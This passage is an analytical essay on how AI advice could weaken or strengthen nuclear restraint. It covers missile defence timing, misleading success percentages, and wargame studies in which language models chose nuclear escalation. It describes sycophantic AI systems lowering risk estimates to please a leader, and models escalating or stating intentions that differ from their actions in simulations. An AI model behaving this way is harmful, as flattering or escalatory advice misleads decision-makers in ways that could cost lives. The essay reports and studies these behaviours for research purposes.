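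### Blocking what survives

A leader might also discount retaliation because of a missile defence. To stop a missile, the defence has to detect the launch, track the missile, tell the warhead from any decoys, guide an interceptor to it and check whether the interceptor hit. CSIS's *Sensors and Command and Control* describes these steps for the American system. AI could speed up the early decisions and might help identify warheads.

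Golden Dome, the missile defence programme President Trump ordered in January 2025, is the clearest example of why speed matters. It is meant to include satellites that ram enemy missiles while their engines are still burning. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) estimates that this would take several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors. In its model, the time available for an interception is the missile's burn time minus the time the defence needs to detect the launch, assess it and release an interceptor.

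Russia's Topol missile burns for about 180 seconds. If the defence needs 45 seconds to react, an interceptor flying at 4 kilometres per second has 135 seconds and can reach a missile 540 kilometres away. A highly automated system with much better sensors might react in 15 seconds, which would extend the reach to 660 kilometres. Each interceptor would cover about 50% more area, so the defence would need roughly a third fewer. This would be a real gain, but the system would leave people almost no time to decide and might attack a peaceful space launch.

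An enemy could more than cancel the gain by building missiles that burn out faster. The physicist Richard Garwin suggested in 1990 that adversaries could build missiles that burn for only 100 seconds. Against such a missile, even the 15-second system reaches 340 kilometres and covers about 40 percent of the area that the slower system covers against a Topol. Stein and colleagues judge that Russia and China could easily develop highly effective countermeasures.

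Telling warheads from decoys would be a different kind of problem for AI, because an enemy has good reason to hide its best decoys until a war. Some weapons also avoid today's American homeland defences. Hypersonic glide vehicles fly at an altitude of 40 to 50 kilometres, and Fetter and Sankaran note that the interceptors meant to protect large areas cannot engage anything below 100 kilometres. Pimpale is more hopeful about defence and thinks AI could cut costs enough for a superpower to afford about 100,000 interceptors in space, roughly ten times the number of satellites now in the Starlink network.

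### Where false estimates come from

Sometimes a country really does become better able to disarm an enemy. Cote (2019) describes how the US Navy built underwater listening arrays during the 1950s, and finds that Soviet missile submarines, unlike American ones, did not stay hidden during the Cold War. An American president who thought those submarines were vulnerable would have had good reason to fear them less. An accurate report that an enemy's weapons are vulnerable can still make war more likely, but a false one lowers the leader's fear while the weapons remain as safe as before.

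No one has data from a real nuclear war to check such a report against, and there is little peacetime data to train AI on. War on the Rocks summarises an argument by Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson that developers have few images of mobile launchers but many of commercial trucks. Simulations can fill the gap, but their results depend on what the designers assume.

One such assumption made space-based defence look much better than it was. In 1990 the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, who argued for a trial of space-based interceptors, assumed that the Soviet SS-18 missile took 600 seconds from launch to release all its warheads. Stein and colleagues calculate that its engines burn for about 250 seconds and that it has released most of its warheads within 360 seconds of launch. If the defence takes 30 seconds to react, assuming 600 seconds instead of 360 roughly triples the area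 each interceptor seems to cover.

Test conditions may also be too easy. Fetter and Sankaran warn that an enemy may never practise with all its countermeasures in peacetime, so an algorithm could track launchers well for years and then fail in a war. Its developers might have time to correct it during a long conventional war, but probably not in the days before a nuclear war. Experts at a RAND workshop also worried that a country might deliberately behave unusually to corrupt the data from which a rival's system learns, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war*.

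Herbert Lin describes a further advantage for the defender in *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), his review of Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. A country knows its own forces better than an attacker does and can test its countermeasures against a simulated attack. The attacker has to plan without knowing what those countermeasures are.

Geist also doubts that more sensors would solve the problem. Someone has to decide which reports to distrust, and the reports alone aren't enough to decide that. The computation needed to combine them may also grow faster than the available computing power. Lin acknowledges that this computing problem is certain only in the worst case, and that approximate answers may be good enough for many battles. But they may not be good enough for a disarming strike, which can fail if it misses a single submarine.

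The people who build or buy a system can also benefit from a high estimate. An office that tries ten algorithms and reports only the best score will tend to overstate how well that algorithm will work, even if it ran every test honestly. Officials may leave out whatever is hard to calculate, as American planners did with fire damage. A sycophantic system may give its users the answer they hope for.

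Military leaders have made such promises before. Lin quotes General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, who predicted in 1996 that by 2025 it would be possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on the Earth's surface. Golden Dome's director, General Michael Guetlein, has called command and control his programme's "secret sauce", but Stein and colleagues note that he has resisted giving details, so outsiders can't tell how much command and control would speed up the defence.

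### What a 95 percent success rate can hide

Suppose an enemy's nuclear forces consist of 300 targets, and an AI planning system estimates a 95 percent chance of destroying each. On average, 15 targets would survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.95 to the 300th power, or about 2 in 10 million.

| Chance of destroying each target | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
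|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | 0.00002% |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.965% | 0.1 | 90% |

A 90 percent chance of destroying every target therefore requires about a 99.965 percent chance of destroying each one. Establishing such a figure would take thousands of realistic trials, which nobody can run against an enemy's hidden forces.

If the system's dashboard reads "95% success", the number may be correct as an average for single targets, but a president could easily take it to mean a 95 percent chance that the enemy will be unable to retaliate. The president would then use 5 percent as the chance of retaliation in the threshold formula, when the true chance is close to 100 percent. Or the figure might measure only how often the system found its target in simulations, as in the Chinese submarine study, and not whether the weapon would hit.

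The calculation also changes if the targets share a source of error. Suppose one recognition program locates all 300, and there is a 5 percent chance that the enemy has learned to fool it. The attacker destroys every weapon if the program works and none if it fails. The average success rate is still 95 percent and the expected number of survivors is still 15, but there is now a 5 percent chance that all 300 survive. The dashboard would look the same whether the errors were independent or shared, and a president would need to know which they were.

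Counting targets can also mislead, because some carry many more weapons than others. Suppose an attacker destroys 299 of 300 targets and misses one submarine with 16 missiles, each carrying four warheads. The attacker has destroyed 99.7 percent of the targets, but the enemy can still retaliate with 64 warheads. If every other target held a single warhead, the attack destroyed only 82 percent of the enemy's warheads.

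The attacker could not rely on missile defence to stop the surviving warheads. Pimpale gives the United States 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of success. Against 64 warheads, they would stop about 24 on average and let 40 through. Against 15 surviving missiles with one warhead each, the defence could fire about three interceptors at each warhead, but the chance of stopping all 15 would still be only about one in five. This assumes that the interceptors fail independently and the enemy uses no decoys.

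### Why a leader might not be persuaded

Leaders have reasons to distrust such estimates. Kennedy stayed cautious even after a secret committee gave him a favourable forecast. A few surviving weapons may also be enough to deter an attack. Even if an estimate of 95 percent is accurate, the remaining 15 weapons give a leader who shares Bundy's horror of losing one city good reason to hold back.

This reply is strong in ordinary times but weaker when a leader expects to be attacked anyway. A plan expected to destroy 285 of 300 targets can then look attractive, even though it would not come close to disarming the enemy. If a shared error means that 150 targets would actually survive, a leader who carries out the plan will have started a nuclear war for much less protection than the leader expected.

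Past distrust may not carry over to AI either. Fogleman's prediction has not come true, but a leader may think that AI has at last made it possible, and real gains in satellites and sonar give that belief some support. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) identifies the difficulty of judging AI's effect on the military balance as a nuclear risk in its own right, because leaders base their choices on that balance.

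### The side that fears for its weapons

A false claim can also frighten the other side. AI specialists at the RAND workshops doubted that the technology would soon be good enough to matter, but nuclear strategists replied that it would matter if an adversary merely believed it worked. A published figure of 95 percent, even one from a simulation, could therefore make the country that has the technology bolder and its rival more afraid. Shanahan warns that a state that loses confidence in its ability to retaliate has more reason to strike first.

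A worried state can send its mobile launchers and bombers away from their bases. This makes them harder to destroy, but it may also look like preparation for an attack. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a rival who sees the state preparing to disperse its weapons may feel pressure to strike before they leave. Better surveillance could increase that pressure by revealing the preparations sooner.

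The state might instead plan to launch before enemy warheads arrive. The United States keeps this option for its silo missiles, and currently requires both satellites and radar to confirm an attack before it launches. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a president would have 14 minutes to decide after radar confirmed an ordinary Russian ballistic attack, but only about 2 minutes if Russia used glide vehicles, even in the most favourable case for radar detection. A false alarm would be very hard to correct in that time.

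Other responses take longer. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) notes that a state can build more nuclear weapons to offset better tracking. RUSI considers this one of two possible explanations for the growth of China's arsenal. The other is that China means to rely more on nuclear blackmail. A state can also automate its retaliation, with a system like the Soviet Perimeter. *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites Lowther and McGiffin's 2019 suggestion that the United States might need an automated response system that uses AI. An attacker who knew of such a system might be more cautious, but an error in it could start a war.

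AI could also make a worried state safer. According to Lin, Geist thinks AI would be most useful to the defender, for developing countermeasures. Fetter and Sankaran say that large networks of small satellites would be harder to destroy than the few big ones that now carry warnings and orders. A government that trusted these protections would have less reason to launch early, but it would have to judge them without knowing how well its rival's algorithms worked.

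## How AI advice could change a leader's sense of danger

An AI system could get every fact about the enemy's forces right and still change how dangerous a strike seems to the leader using it. For example, seeing a scenario repeatedly may make it less shocking, or an exact percentage may make a guess look like a measurement. Few people have tested these effects on anyone comparable to a head of government, so the case for them rests mainly on argument.

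### Synthetic foresight

The most developed account is James Johnson's *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Security*. Johnson, who teaches strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, starts from the difference between forecasting and foresight. Forecasters use data to estimate how likely an event is. Planners who practise foresight imagine many futures, including unlikely ones, so that fewer will surprise them. A war game in which China fires a nuclear missile at Guam is an exercise in foresight, and its players don't take it for a prediction.

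Johnson thinks generative AI, which produces text, images and simulations on request, blurs this difference. It can present an imagined future with a percentage and a convincing animation, and leaders may mistake it for a forecast. He calls the result synthetic foresight and describes three ways it could make a nuclear crisis worse.

AI advice could make extreme scenarios familiar. Johnson imagines a model that often predicts a Chinese nuclear response to American naval activity in the Taiwan Strait. Even if history makes this implausible, he argues, the repetition could make extreme responses seem normal to American planners and eventually influence doctrine. Human analysts have had a reason to avoid such forecasts, because those who predict unlikely events are usually wrong and look foolish. Software has no reputation to protect and can generate hundreds of these forecasts.

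Of Johnson's mechanisms, only familiarity bears directly on lost fear, and its effect could go either way. In the deterrence model, repeated exposure might lower *T*, how bad a leader thinks it would be to break the taboo. But a planner who repeatedly watches China retaliate might also raise *r*, the believed chance of retaliation, and become more careful about where American ships sail. Johnson allows for both effects, warning of numbed decision-makers and of an "automated alarmist mindset". Familiarity may have numbed the Cold War think-tank analysts whose calm about huge death tolls troubled Bundy, since they worked with such numbers daily. But they also had no responsibility for the decision, which may explain their calm just as well.

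In Johnson's next mechanism, an AI system labels an ambiguous act as hostile. When Iran retaliated against an American base in Qatar in 2025, it took care to avoid casualties, and human analysts recognised this restraint. Johnson thinks an AI system might have classed the attack simply as aggression. In a story he sets in 2029, an Indian system reports a 74 percent chance that Pakistan is preparing nuclear signals, partly because fuel convoys are moving at night. An analyst points out that the convoys match Pakistan's annual exercise, but India disperses some of its forces anyway, and a Pakistani system classifies that as preparation for an attack. Such mistakes make leaders more afraid by raising *q*, the chance they assign to the enemy striking first.

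The remaining mechanism is a forecast that provokes what it predicts. In Johnson's other story, an American system called Starfire estimates an 82 percent chance of Chinese missile strikes on Guam or Okinawa. American forces go on alert, China mobilises its missile brigades in response, and Starfire raises its estimate to 95 percent. That raises the odds from about 4.6 to 1 to 19 to 1, which is justified only if China was about four times as likely to mobilise when planning a strike as when not planning one. But China had just watched American forces disperse, and would probably have mobilised in either case. If so, the mobilisation was little evidence of Chinese intentions, and the estimate should have stayed near 82 percent.

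Johnson wrote both stories with help from language models, including ChatGPT, and presents them as stress tests rather than predictions. They show that the mechanisms are coherent, but not how often anything similar would happen. In both stories, the leaders escalate because they are frightened, so Johnson makes a stronger case that AI could cause false alarms than that it could cause complacency.

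### Numbers with no record behind them

The system that advises the fictional president in *AI In The Line Of Fire* puts the risk of escalation at 14.2 percent. No one can check such a figure for nuclear escalation the way they can check weather forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 14 percent chance of rain on each of 100 days, it should rain on about 14 of them.

Suppose historians agreed on 20 past crises that resembled the president's, none of which led to nuclear use. If the true risk of nuclear use in each had been 0.5 percent, the chance of all 20 ending without it would have been about 90 percent. If the risk had been 5 percent, that chance would still have been about 36 percent. A leader willing to accept a risk of up to 1 percent would find a strike acceptable at the lower figure but not at the higher one. The record is too thin to show which figure is right, so it can't support an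 estimate precise to a tenth of a percent.

Software can still report the probability of escalation to a decimal place. If a system simulates the crisis a million times and 14.2 percent of the runs escalate, the margin of error from chance is only about 0.07 of a percentage point. But that margin doesn't account for errors in the simulation's assumptions. If its designers assumed that the enemy would always recognise a limited strike as limited, all million runs share that assumption. Messmer identifies a related problem, which is that data from peacetime differ from data in a crisis. A language model can also write a percentage without running any simulation, because the reports it was trained on contain many percentages.

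Consulting several AI systems may not help much. Johnson warns that they may agree because developers built them in similar ways, so if a president gets answers of 13, 14 and 15 percent, their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

False precision could reduce fear by making a catastrophe look like an ordinary risk. An adviser who says "this could end in nuclear war, and I don't know how likely that is" leaves the president to imagine the worst. A president given a figure of 14.2 percent can compare it with 20 percent for one option and 9 percent for another, and may choose the 9 percent option with some relief. An exact number can also frighten, as Starfire's does, but it does the most harm by hiding how little anyone knows. That uncertainty may have been the main reason to wait.

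### Advice that agrees with the leader

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with what a user already believes or wants. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often rate agreement highly. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that five AI assistants tended to shift their answers towards the user's stated views, and that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it made the model too flattering.

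A president who wants to destroy an enemy missile base might ask an AI system how to do it without provoking a nuclear response. A good adviser would question whether that is possible, but a sycophantic system would assume it is, describe a plan, and explain why the enemy would probably accept the strike. If the president called its estimate of the risk too gloomy, the system might find reasons to lower it.

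A leader can get the same result from a system with no such tendency. Suppose a system's estimates of the chance of retaliation average 12 percent but vary with the wording of the question, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If a leader asks in five different ways and remembers only the lowest answer, that answer will average about 7 percent. A leader who is willing to strike only when the chance is below 10 percent would then be willing to strike, even though the system's average estimate is above that threshold.

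Leaders have always had flatterers, and even without AI the Soviet General Staff adjusted its models to make nuclear war look less destructive. AI makes agreement easier to obtain, though. A president has to overrule a general in front of other people, but can reword a question to an AI in private as often as he or she likes. Sycophancy strengthens whatever the leader already leans towards, whether that is caution or a suspicion that an attack is imminent. It therefore weakens restraint mainly in leaders who already want to act, for whom restraint matters most.

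AI support might also make the decision feel less like the leader's own. RSIS suggests that anyone whose task was to launch a nuclear weapon would feel less pressure if AI had supported the decision, and would therefore launch more readily. It treats this claim as intuitive and offers no measurements. The claim seems more plausible for a staff officer drafting options than for a president, whom everyone would hold responsible whatever the AI recommended. SIPRI warns that opaque recommendations can bias a decision-maker towards acting. This may be because it is hard to argue with a recommendation when nobody can see the reasoning behind it.

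### Filtered information in autocracies

In a dictatorship, subordinates who fear punishment may report what their superiors want to hear. An AI model that learns from these distorted reports can then produce output that looks like independent confirmation of them. In the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue that AI can damage autocratic regimes by reinforcing their ideologies and fantasies at the expense of a finer understanding of the world. They think much of the resulting bias would be invisible, especially to leaders, who would then struggle to correct it.

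Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shows how AI trained on poor intelligence could mislead a leader in a nuclear crisis. Johnson argues that a deferential and conformist culture produced poor intelligence, which led Moscow to underestimate both Ukrainian resistance and Western resolve. Suppose the same agencies had trained a model on their own assessments of NATO and asked it how the alliance would respond to a nuclear strike in Ukraine. It would probably have predicted a weak response. Vladimir Putin would then have had two assessments that the risk was low, but the model's would have been based on the agencies' own. Johnson notes that the Russian military has described AI as a way to "eliminate uncertainty" in deterrence planning, so it might not have checked whether the two assessments were independent.

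The essay by Farrell and colleagues is about AI and political systems in general, and its argument does not always imply that leaders would become less afraid. Officials who filtered information for VRYAN, the KGB's computer model, made Soviet leaders more afraid. Democracies can also punish unwelcome analysis. According to Johnson, American analysts knew before the Iraq war that playing down Saddam Hussein's weapons would anger their superiors.

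AI could help a dictator learn what dishonest subordinates hide. Software could compare satellite images of the country's own missile bases with their commanders' reports and expose units that were less ready than claimed. That would tend to make the dictator more cautious, if the officials running the software dared to pass on the results.

### Orlando's defence of human doubt

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College in Kansas, defends the doubt, fear and caution that AI advice might weaken. His article "Salvific User Error: A Classical Take on AI and Nuclear Deterrence" appeared in 2026 in *Survival*, the journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies. According to the news outlet RTVI, which quotes the article at length in Russian, Orlando thinks a purely rational approach to deterrence leads to disaster. He thinks these reactions help to keep deterrence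 stable, even though they may look like flaws. He draws on Brodie and Schelling for the idea that deterrence needs time, communication and the chance to reconsider.

His historical examples are false alarms. On 5 October 1960, a radar station in Greenland told the North American air defence command that there was a 99.9 percent probability of a Soviet missile attack. Before the command told the president, the station worked out that its signals had bounced off the Moon rising over Norway. The figure was as precise as the fictional president's 14.2 percent, but it was worthless because the system had evidently not allowed for the Moon.

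Orlando's other main case is Stanislav Petrov in 1983. Orlando says that Petrov took no action on the warning, and that Soviet leaders would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had passed it on. This exaggerates what the record shows, since Petrov did report the alarm, but as a false one.

In both cases, people reasoned better than the machine because they knew things its designers had left out. The radar station identified the source of the echo, and Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve more than five missiles. These cases are a good argument for keeping people who doubt the machine, but they give less support to the idea that leaders should be afraid, because fear did not overrule reason in either one.

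Orlando mostly opposes letting AI decide on a launch, and he accepts its use for data analysis, intelligence and making systems more reliable. But his argument also applies to advice, because a tool that removes a leader's hesitation could do harm even if the leader still gives the order. He also thinks automation might strengthen deterrence, because an attacker has more to fear if they suspect that retaliation will be automatic, with no human conscience to delay it. Orlando compares this to the "madman theory", the idea that a leader can gain by seeming irrational enough to carry out a ruinous threat.

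### How AI could strengthen restraint

Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler, who study trust and diplomacy between enemies, also start from the fact that AI feels no fear, but they are more hopeful about it. In an article in the *Australian Journal of International Affairs*, summarised in Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, they argue that AI can offer an unemotional view of a crisis and help leaders work out the different motives an enemy might have. They want it to complement human judgement, not replace it, because it can't feel the fear or trust that moves the people in the crisis.

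Here detachment could help leaders feel more empathy. An angry or frightened president may assume that an enemy who disperses its missiles is preparing to attack. An AI analysis could suggest other explanations, including that the enemy is afraid. Wheeler and Ken Booth had earlier used the term "security dilemma sensibility" for the ability to see that an enemy may be acting out of fear, and that one's own actions may have caused it. Reagan showed this ability when he wondered whether the Soviets were "scared of us". A system that raised this possibility early in every crisis would tend to lower *q* and make a pre-emptive strike less likely. It would not change *r*, so the fear of retaliation would remain.

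Johnson doubts that the detachment would survive a real crisis, because frightened people would still be reading the output. The detachment also carries a risk. A system that lists an enemy's motives in an even tone will describe the deaths of millions the same way, and large death tolls already move people less than they should. A leader might need calm analysis of the enemy's intentions but a much less calm account of what a strike would do.

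AI could also test wishful plans. In 1962, for example, a system could have varied each assumption in the plan to invade Cuba and shown which errors would be disastrous. McNamara's count of Soviet personnel on the island was far too low. The system would not have revealed that error, but it might have given Kennedy a reason to have the count checked by showing how much the plan depended on it. Johnson accepts that AI can challenge assumptions in this way. Someone other than the leader who wants the plan to pass should probably set up the test.

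Some American writers on national security want to go further. Sotiriadis (2024), in *Integrating GenAI and Strategic Foresight for 21st Century National Security*, proposes a "cognitive operating system" that would use generative AI to turn huge amounts of data into insights for national strategy. Peters argues that if AI can predict an adversary's response better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. His argument depends on that condition, and the record of nuclear crises is too short to establish it.

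Leo Keay avoids this difficulty by mapping the ways a crisis could develop rather than trying to predict its course. In the work he describes for RUSI, he gives a language model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, has it weigh escalation against restraint, and runs each scenario hundreds of times. In his simulated wars between the United States and China, nuclear use usually begins when one side is about to lose a regional war, well before its survival is at stake. It is usually limited and rarely brings a decisive victory. It usually leads to stalemate, a pause or bargaining amid severe damage.

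A leader could draw opposite lessons from this map. If nuclear strikes seldom bring victory, *G*, the expected gain, is small and restraint makes sense. But if nuclear war usually stays limited, *L*, the expected loss, is smaller too, and a strike looks less like suicide. Keay calls limited nuclear war dangerous but "not purely suicidal". A president losing a war over Taiwan might find that reassuring and draw the lesson Johnson fears, even though the tool was meant to encourage caution. Keay's tabletop exercises with people pointed to the same threshold for nuclear use, but that agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because he had already given the model lessons from war games.

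AI might also make the effects of nuclear weapons easier to imagine, by showing a president the centre of their own capital after a retaliatory strike. In survey experiments, detailed descriptions of a nuclear blast have reduced support for strikes. But Johnson sees emotionally powerful simulations as dangerous, because stress can narrow attention and speed up risky decisions. Both views are plausible, and the effect may depend on what the simulation shows. Seeing the results of retaliation gives a leader a reason not to strike, but waiting looks dangerous when the images are of incoming enemy missiles, like those Starfire displays.

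There are some signs of practical benefit. Johnson cites reports that analytic tools helped clarify activity at Pakistani military bases during a recent crisis with India, making it less likely that anyone would mistake routine movements for nuclear preparations. He also describes a war game about Taiwan that the Carnegie Endowment hosted in 2024, in which leaders delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. Johnson worries that such caution could raise tensions when a commander needs to act quickly. In a nuclear crisis, the delay might equally give leaders time to reconsider, which Orlando wants to protect.

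A more basic objection is that leaders won't listen to AI advice. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that politicians trust their own judgement too much to let a machine overrule it. That confidence would keep a cautious leader from following reckless advice, but it would offer no protection if the system agreed with a leader who was already reckless. The essay also suggests that a leader who believed his military AI was 85 percent better than the enemy's "might feel invincible". Such a leader could lose his fear without asking the system for advice.

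### What observations would favour each side

Each side may be right about some leaders. Johnson (2026), in *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making*, borrows the psychologist Philip Tetlock's distinction between "foxes", who think flexibly and in probabilities, and "hedgehogs", who hold to one doctrine. He expects the two types to differ in when they trust, question or override the same advice. An experiment that reported only the average reaction could miss these differences.

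The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* recommends experimental war games, in which researchers control what varies between games. One group of officials could see five simulated nuclear exchanges and another fifty before both played the same crisis. If the group that saw fifty was more willing to strike, even though both groups estimated the same chance of retaliation, that would support Johnson's fear of familiarity. If that group instead found more flaws in the plan and struck less often, that would support Keay.

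A similar game could test the worry about false precision by telling some players that the risk of escalation is 14.2 percent and others that it is between 4 and 24 percent. The worry would be supported if the exact figure made players more willing to act. If Holmes and Wheeler are right, players with an AI analysis will more often name fear as a possible reason for the enemy's alert and will wait longer before responding. Settling sooner on a hostile explanation would instead support Johnson's account of misreading.

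Researchers can test for sycophancy without any players. They can give a system the same facts twice, once for a president who wants to strike and once for a president who wants to wait. If the estimated chance of retaliation is lower for the first president, the system is fitting its estimates to what each president wants to hear. If the estimates match, the system could be a useful check on both.

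Outsiders will find filtered information much harder to observe in autocracies, because they rarely see what a dictator's advisers report or what data the advisers give their machines. Historians learned about VRYAN's scores only after the Soviet Union collapsed, and they still don't know how much the Politburo relied on them.

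## How language models behave in simulated nuclear decisions

Researchers can have a language model play a leader in an imaginary crisis and count how often it uses nuclear weapons. The results give some idea of what a real leader might hear from an AI tool, so they are relevant to step 3 of the claim, that AI tools can change a leader's understanding or fear. They can't show whether the leader would listen, and none of these studies measures a human leader's fear.

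Two studies from 2024 led people to expect language models to escalate. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations in a wargame. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of these models escalated, suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when details of the scenario changed.

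Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford, who worked on both studies, told Politico, "The AI is always playing Curtis LeMay," The Decoder reports. LeMay was an American general known for his aggressive Cold War stance. Schneider said her team didn't really know why the models behaved this way but suspected the training data.

### Payne's tournament

The best-known study since then, Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. Over the 21 games and 329 turns, the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

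The players led two fictional powers based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads, a smaller army and a cautious young president who worried about looking weak. Beta had 347 warheads, 140 army divisions and an unpredictable premier who liked dramatic gestures.

On each turn, a model assessed the crisis and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose what it would actually do, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne gave each option a score, but the models saw only the descriptions. Announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration scored 125, a tactical strike on a military target 450, a threat to destroy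 major cities 850, and all-out nuclear attack 1,000.

In 95 percent of the games at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, and in 76 percent at least one side made strategic nuclear threats. The only game in which neither side reached the level of tactical use must have been GPT-5.2's game against itself, because neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns.

The 95 percent figure is easy to misread because Payne seems to count any action scoring 450 or more as tactical use, which would include threats against cities that need not involve an explosion. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) used the same percentage for something milder, the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling. A game also counts even if a player reached 450 only once. A critical essay on the forum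 LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that even the most aggressive model chose actions at that level or above no more than 11 percent of the time.

Opponents usually did not back off after nuclear threats or strikes. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, most of them short of use, and found that opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of them. For actions at the tactical level or above, the paper gives 18 percent in one place and 14 percent (4 of 28) in another. Payne concludes that the threats usually failed to deter. To be sure of that, we would also need to know how often opponents de-escalated after ordinary military moves. If they did so only 10 percent of the time, for example, nuclear threats would have worked better than the 25 percent suggests.

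No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming, but the game's design may explain much of it. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Several of the scenarios also warned that backing down would lead to a wave of defections or challenges.

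### Deadlines and accidents

Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other twelve ended after 12, 15 or 20 turns unless one side had already won outright, and the side holding more territory at the deadline won.

GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when games had a deadline. It reached the tactical level in all of those games, compared with 17 percent of its games without a deadline. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175, which means moving tactical weapons forward, to 900, which falls between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning. It won six of its eight games with a deadline and lost all four of its games against other models without one. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one, partly because it had come to predict restraint from GPT-5.2.

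GPT-5.2's written reasoning gives a clue to what changed. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 wrote that there was no later turn in which to recover, and that using nuclear weapons "could invite retaliation, but the alternative is certain strategic defeat." In the deterrence model, the deadline made waiting as bad as losing the game. Expecting an attack has a similar effect on a frightened leader.

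The deadline also protected a player that attacked on the final turn, because the game ended before its opponent could retaliate. GPT-5.2 wrote as though retaliation were possible, so it may not have been exploiting this, but the rules made a late strike much safer than in a real war, where the other side could still retaliate after the deadline.

Payne acknowledges that the effects of the deadlines can't be fully separated from those of the scenarios. The games without deadlines were about alliances and about a rising power challenging a declining one. Those with deadlines included a regime fighting for its survival and a country expecting a nuclear attack within hours. Payne also mentions earlier rounds in which GPT-5.2 played the expected-attack scenario without an enforced deadline and de-escalated. Those rounds are closer to a fair comparison because the scenario is the same, but Payne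 gives no figures for them.

Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. A model chose that outcome in only one of them, and a rule that simulated accidents caused it in the other two. Whenever a player chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps higher. Only that player knew that the change was an accident. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning, and the rule turned it into an attack on the enemy's cities. In another, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical strikes that it called "strictly limited to military targets", and the rule raised them three steps, also to an attack on cities.

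The LessWrong essay objects that accidents could only escalate and that Payne's totals for each model include them. It counts 46 accidents, with at least one in 86 percent of the games. The objection to the totals is sound, because an action the program substituted is poor evidence of what a model was willing to do. Payne makes clear that GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but elsewhere describes it as "willing to reach 1000".

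The rule is easier to defend as a simulation of a crisis. An unauthorised launch makes a crisis worse, and GPT-5.2's plan for a limited strike failed because of the kind of accident that Schelling thought made nuclear crises dangerous.

### What the models knew and what they had to lose

Payne's *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a summary for King's College London, reports that the models seldom expressed horror at all-out nuclear war, although they "had been reminded about the devastating implications." The scenario texts printed in the paper contain few such reminders. One warns that a miscalculation could have catastrophic consequences. Another says that the nuclear taboo exists for good reason, but that all options must be considered when the alternative is national annihilation. The scenario about an expected attack instead tells the player that the side that hesitates "faces total annihilation",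 and that success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent is ready. The models may have received reminders in other instructions, and the menu described the highest option as an attack on population centres. But none of the printed scenarios describes burned cities, fallout or famine, the sort of detail that reduced support for nuclear strikes in experiments with people.

The one deliberate choice of all-out war came in the expected-attack story. Gemini, playing against GPT-5.2, launched on the fourth turn because it judged that it was running out of time to strike first. In a game against Gemini, Claude responded to the same story with suspicion. It noted that its intelligence was only of moderate confidence and that acting on a mistake could start the war it wanted to avoid, and it opened by pulling its forces back. This first response was close to the doubt that Orlando hopes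 people will keep, though Claude presumably felt no fear. Claude later escalated and won.

Payne offers two possible explanations for the missing taboo. The first is that models lack human fear. Kennedy and Khrushchev were intensely afraid in 1962, and the taboo may depend partly on gut reactions to images such as those of Hiroshima, whereas a model reasons about nuclear war in the abstract. The second is that the human record is too short to prove that the taboo is strong. No great-power crisis has yet led to nuclear use, but because of survivorship bias this may show only that no crisis has pressed leaders hard enough. If so, the models might be behaving as people would under enough pressure.

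The tournament results don't show which reading is correct. The second requires evidence that the models behave as people would at the top of the escalation ladder, where there are no human decisions to compare them with. The first fits the results, but the rules also gave players very little reason to fear nuclear war. Nuclear combat weakened both sides' armed forces, but the outcome depended on territory, and the deaths of a player's citizens didn't lower its score. If both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, the game ended in mutual destruction, but a player that chose it alone could win. In the deterrence model, these rules make *L*, the loss from retaliation, very small. A human volunteer playing under them might also use nuclear weapons freely, despite being as afraid of a real war as anyone else.

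### One question at a time

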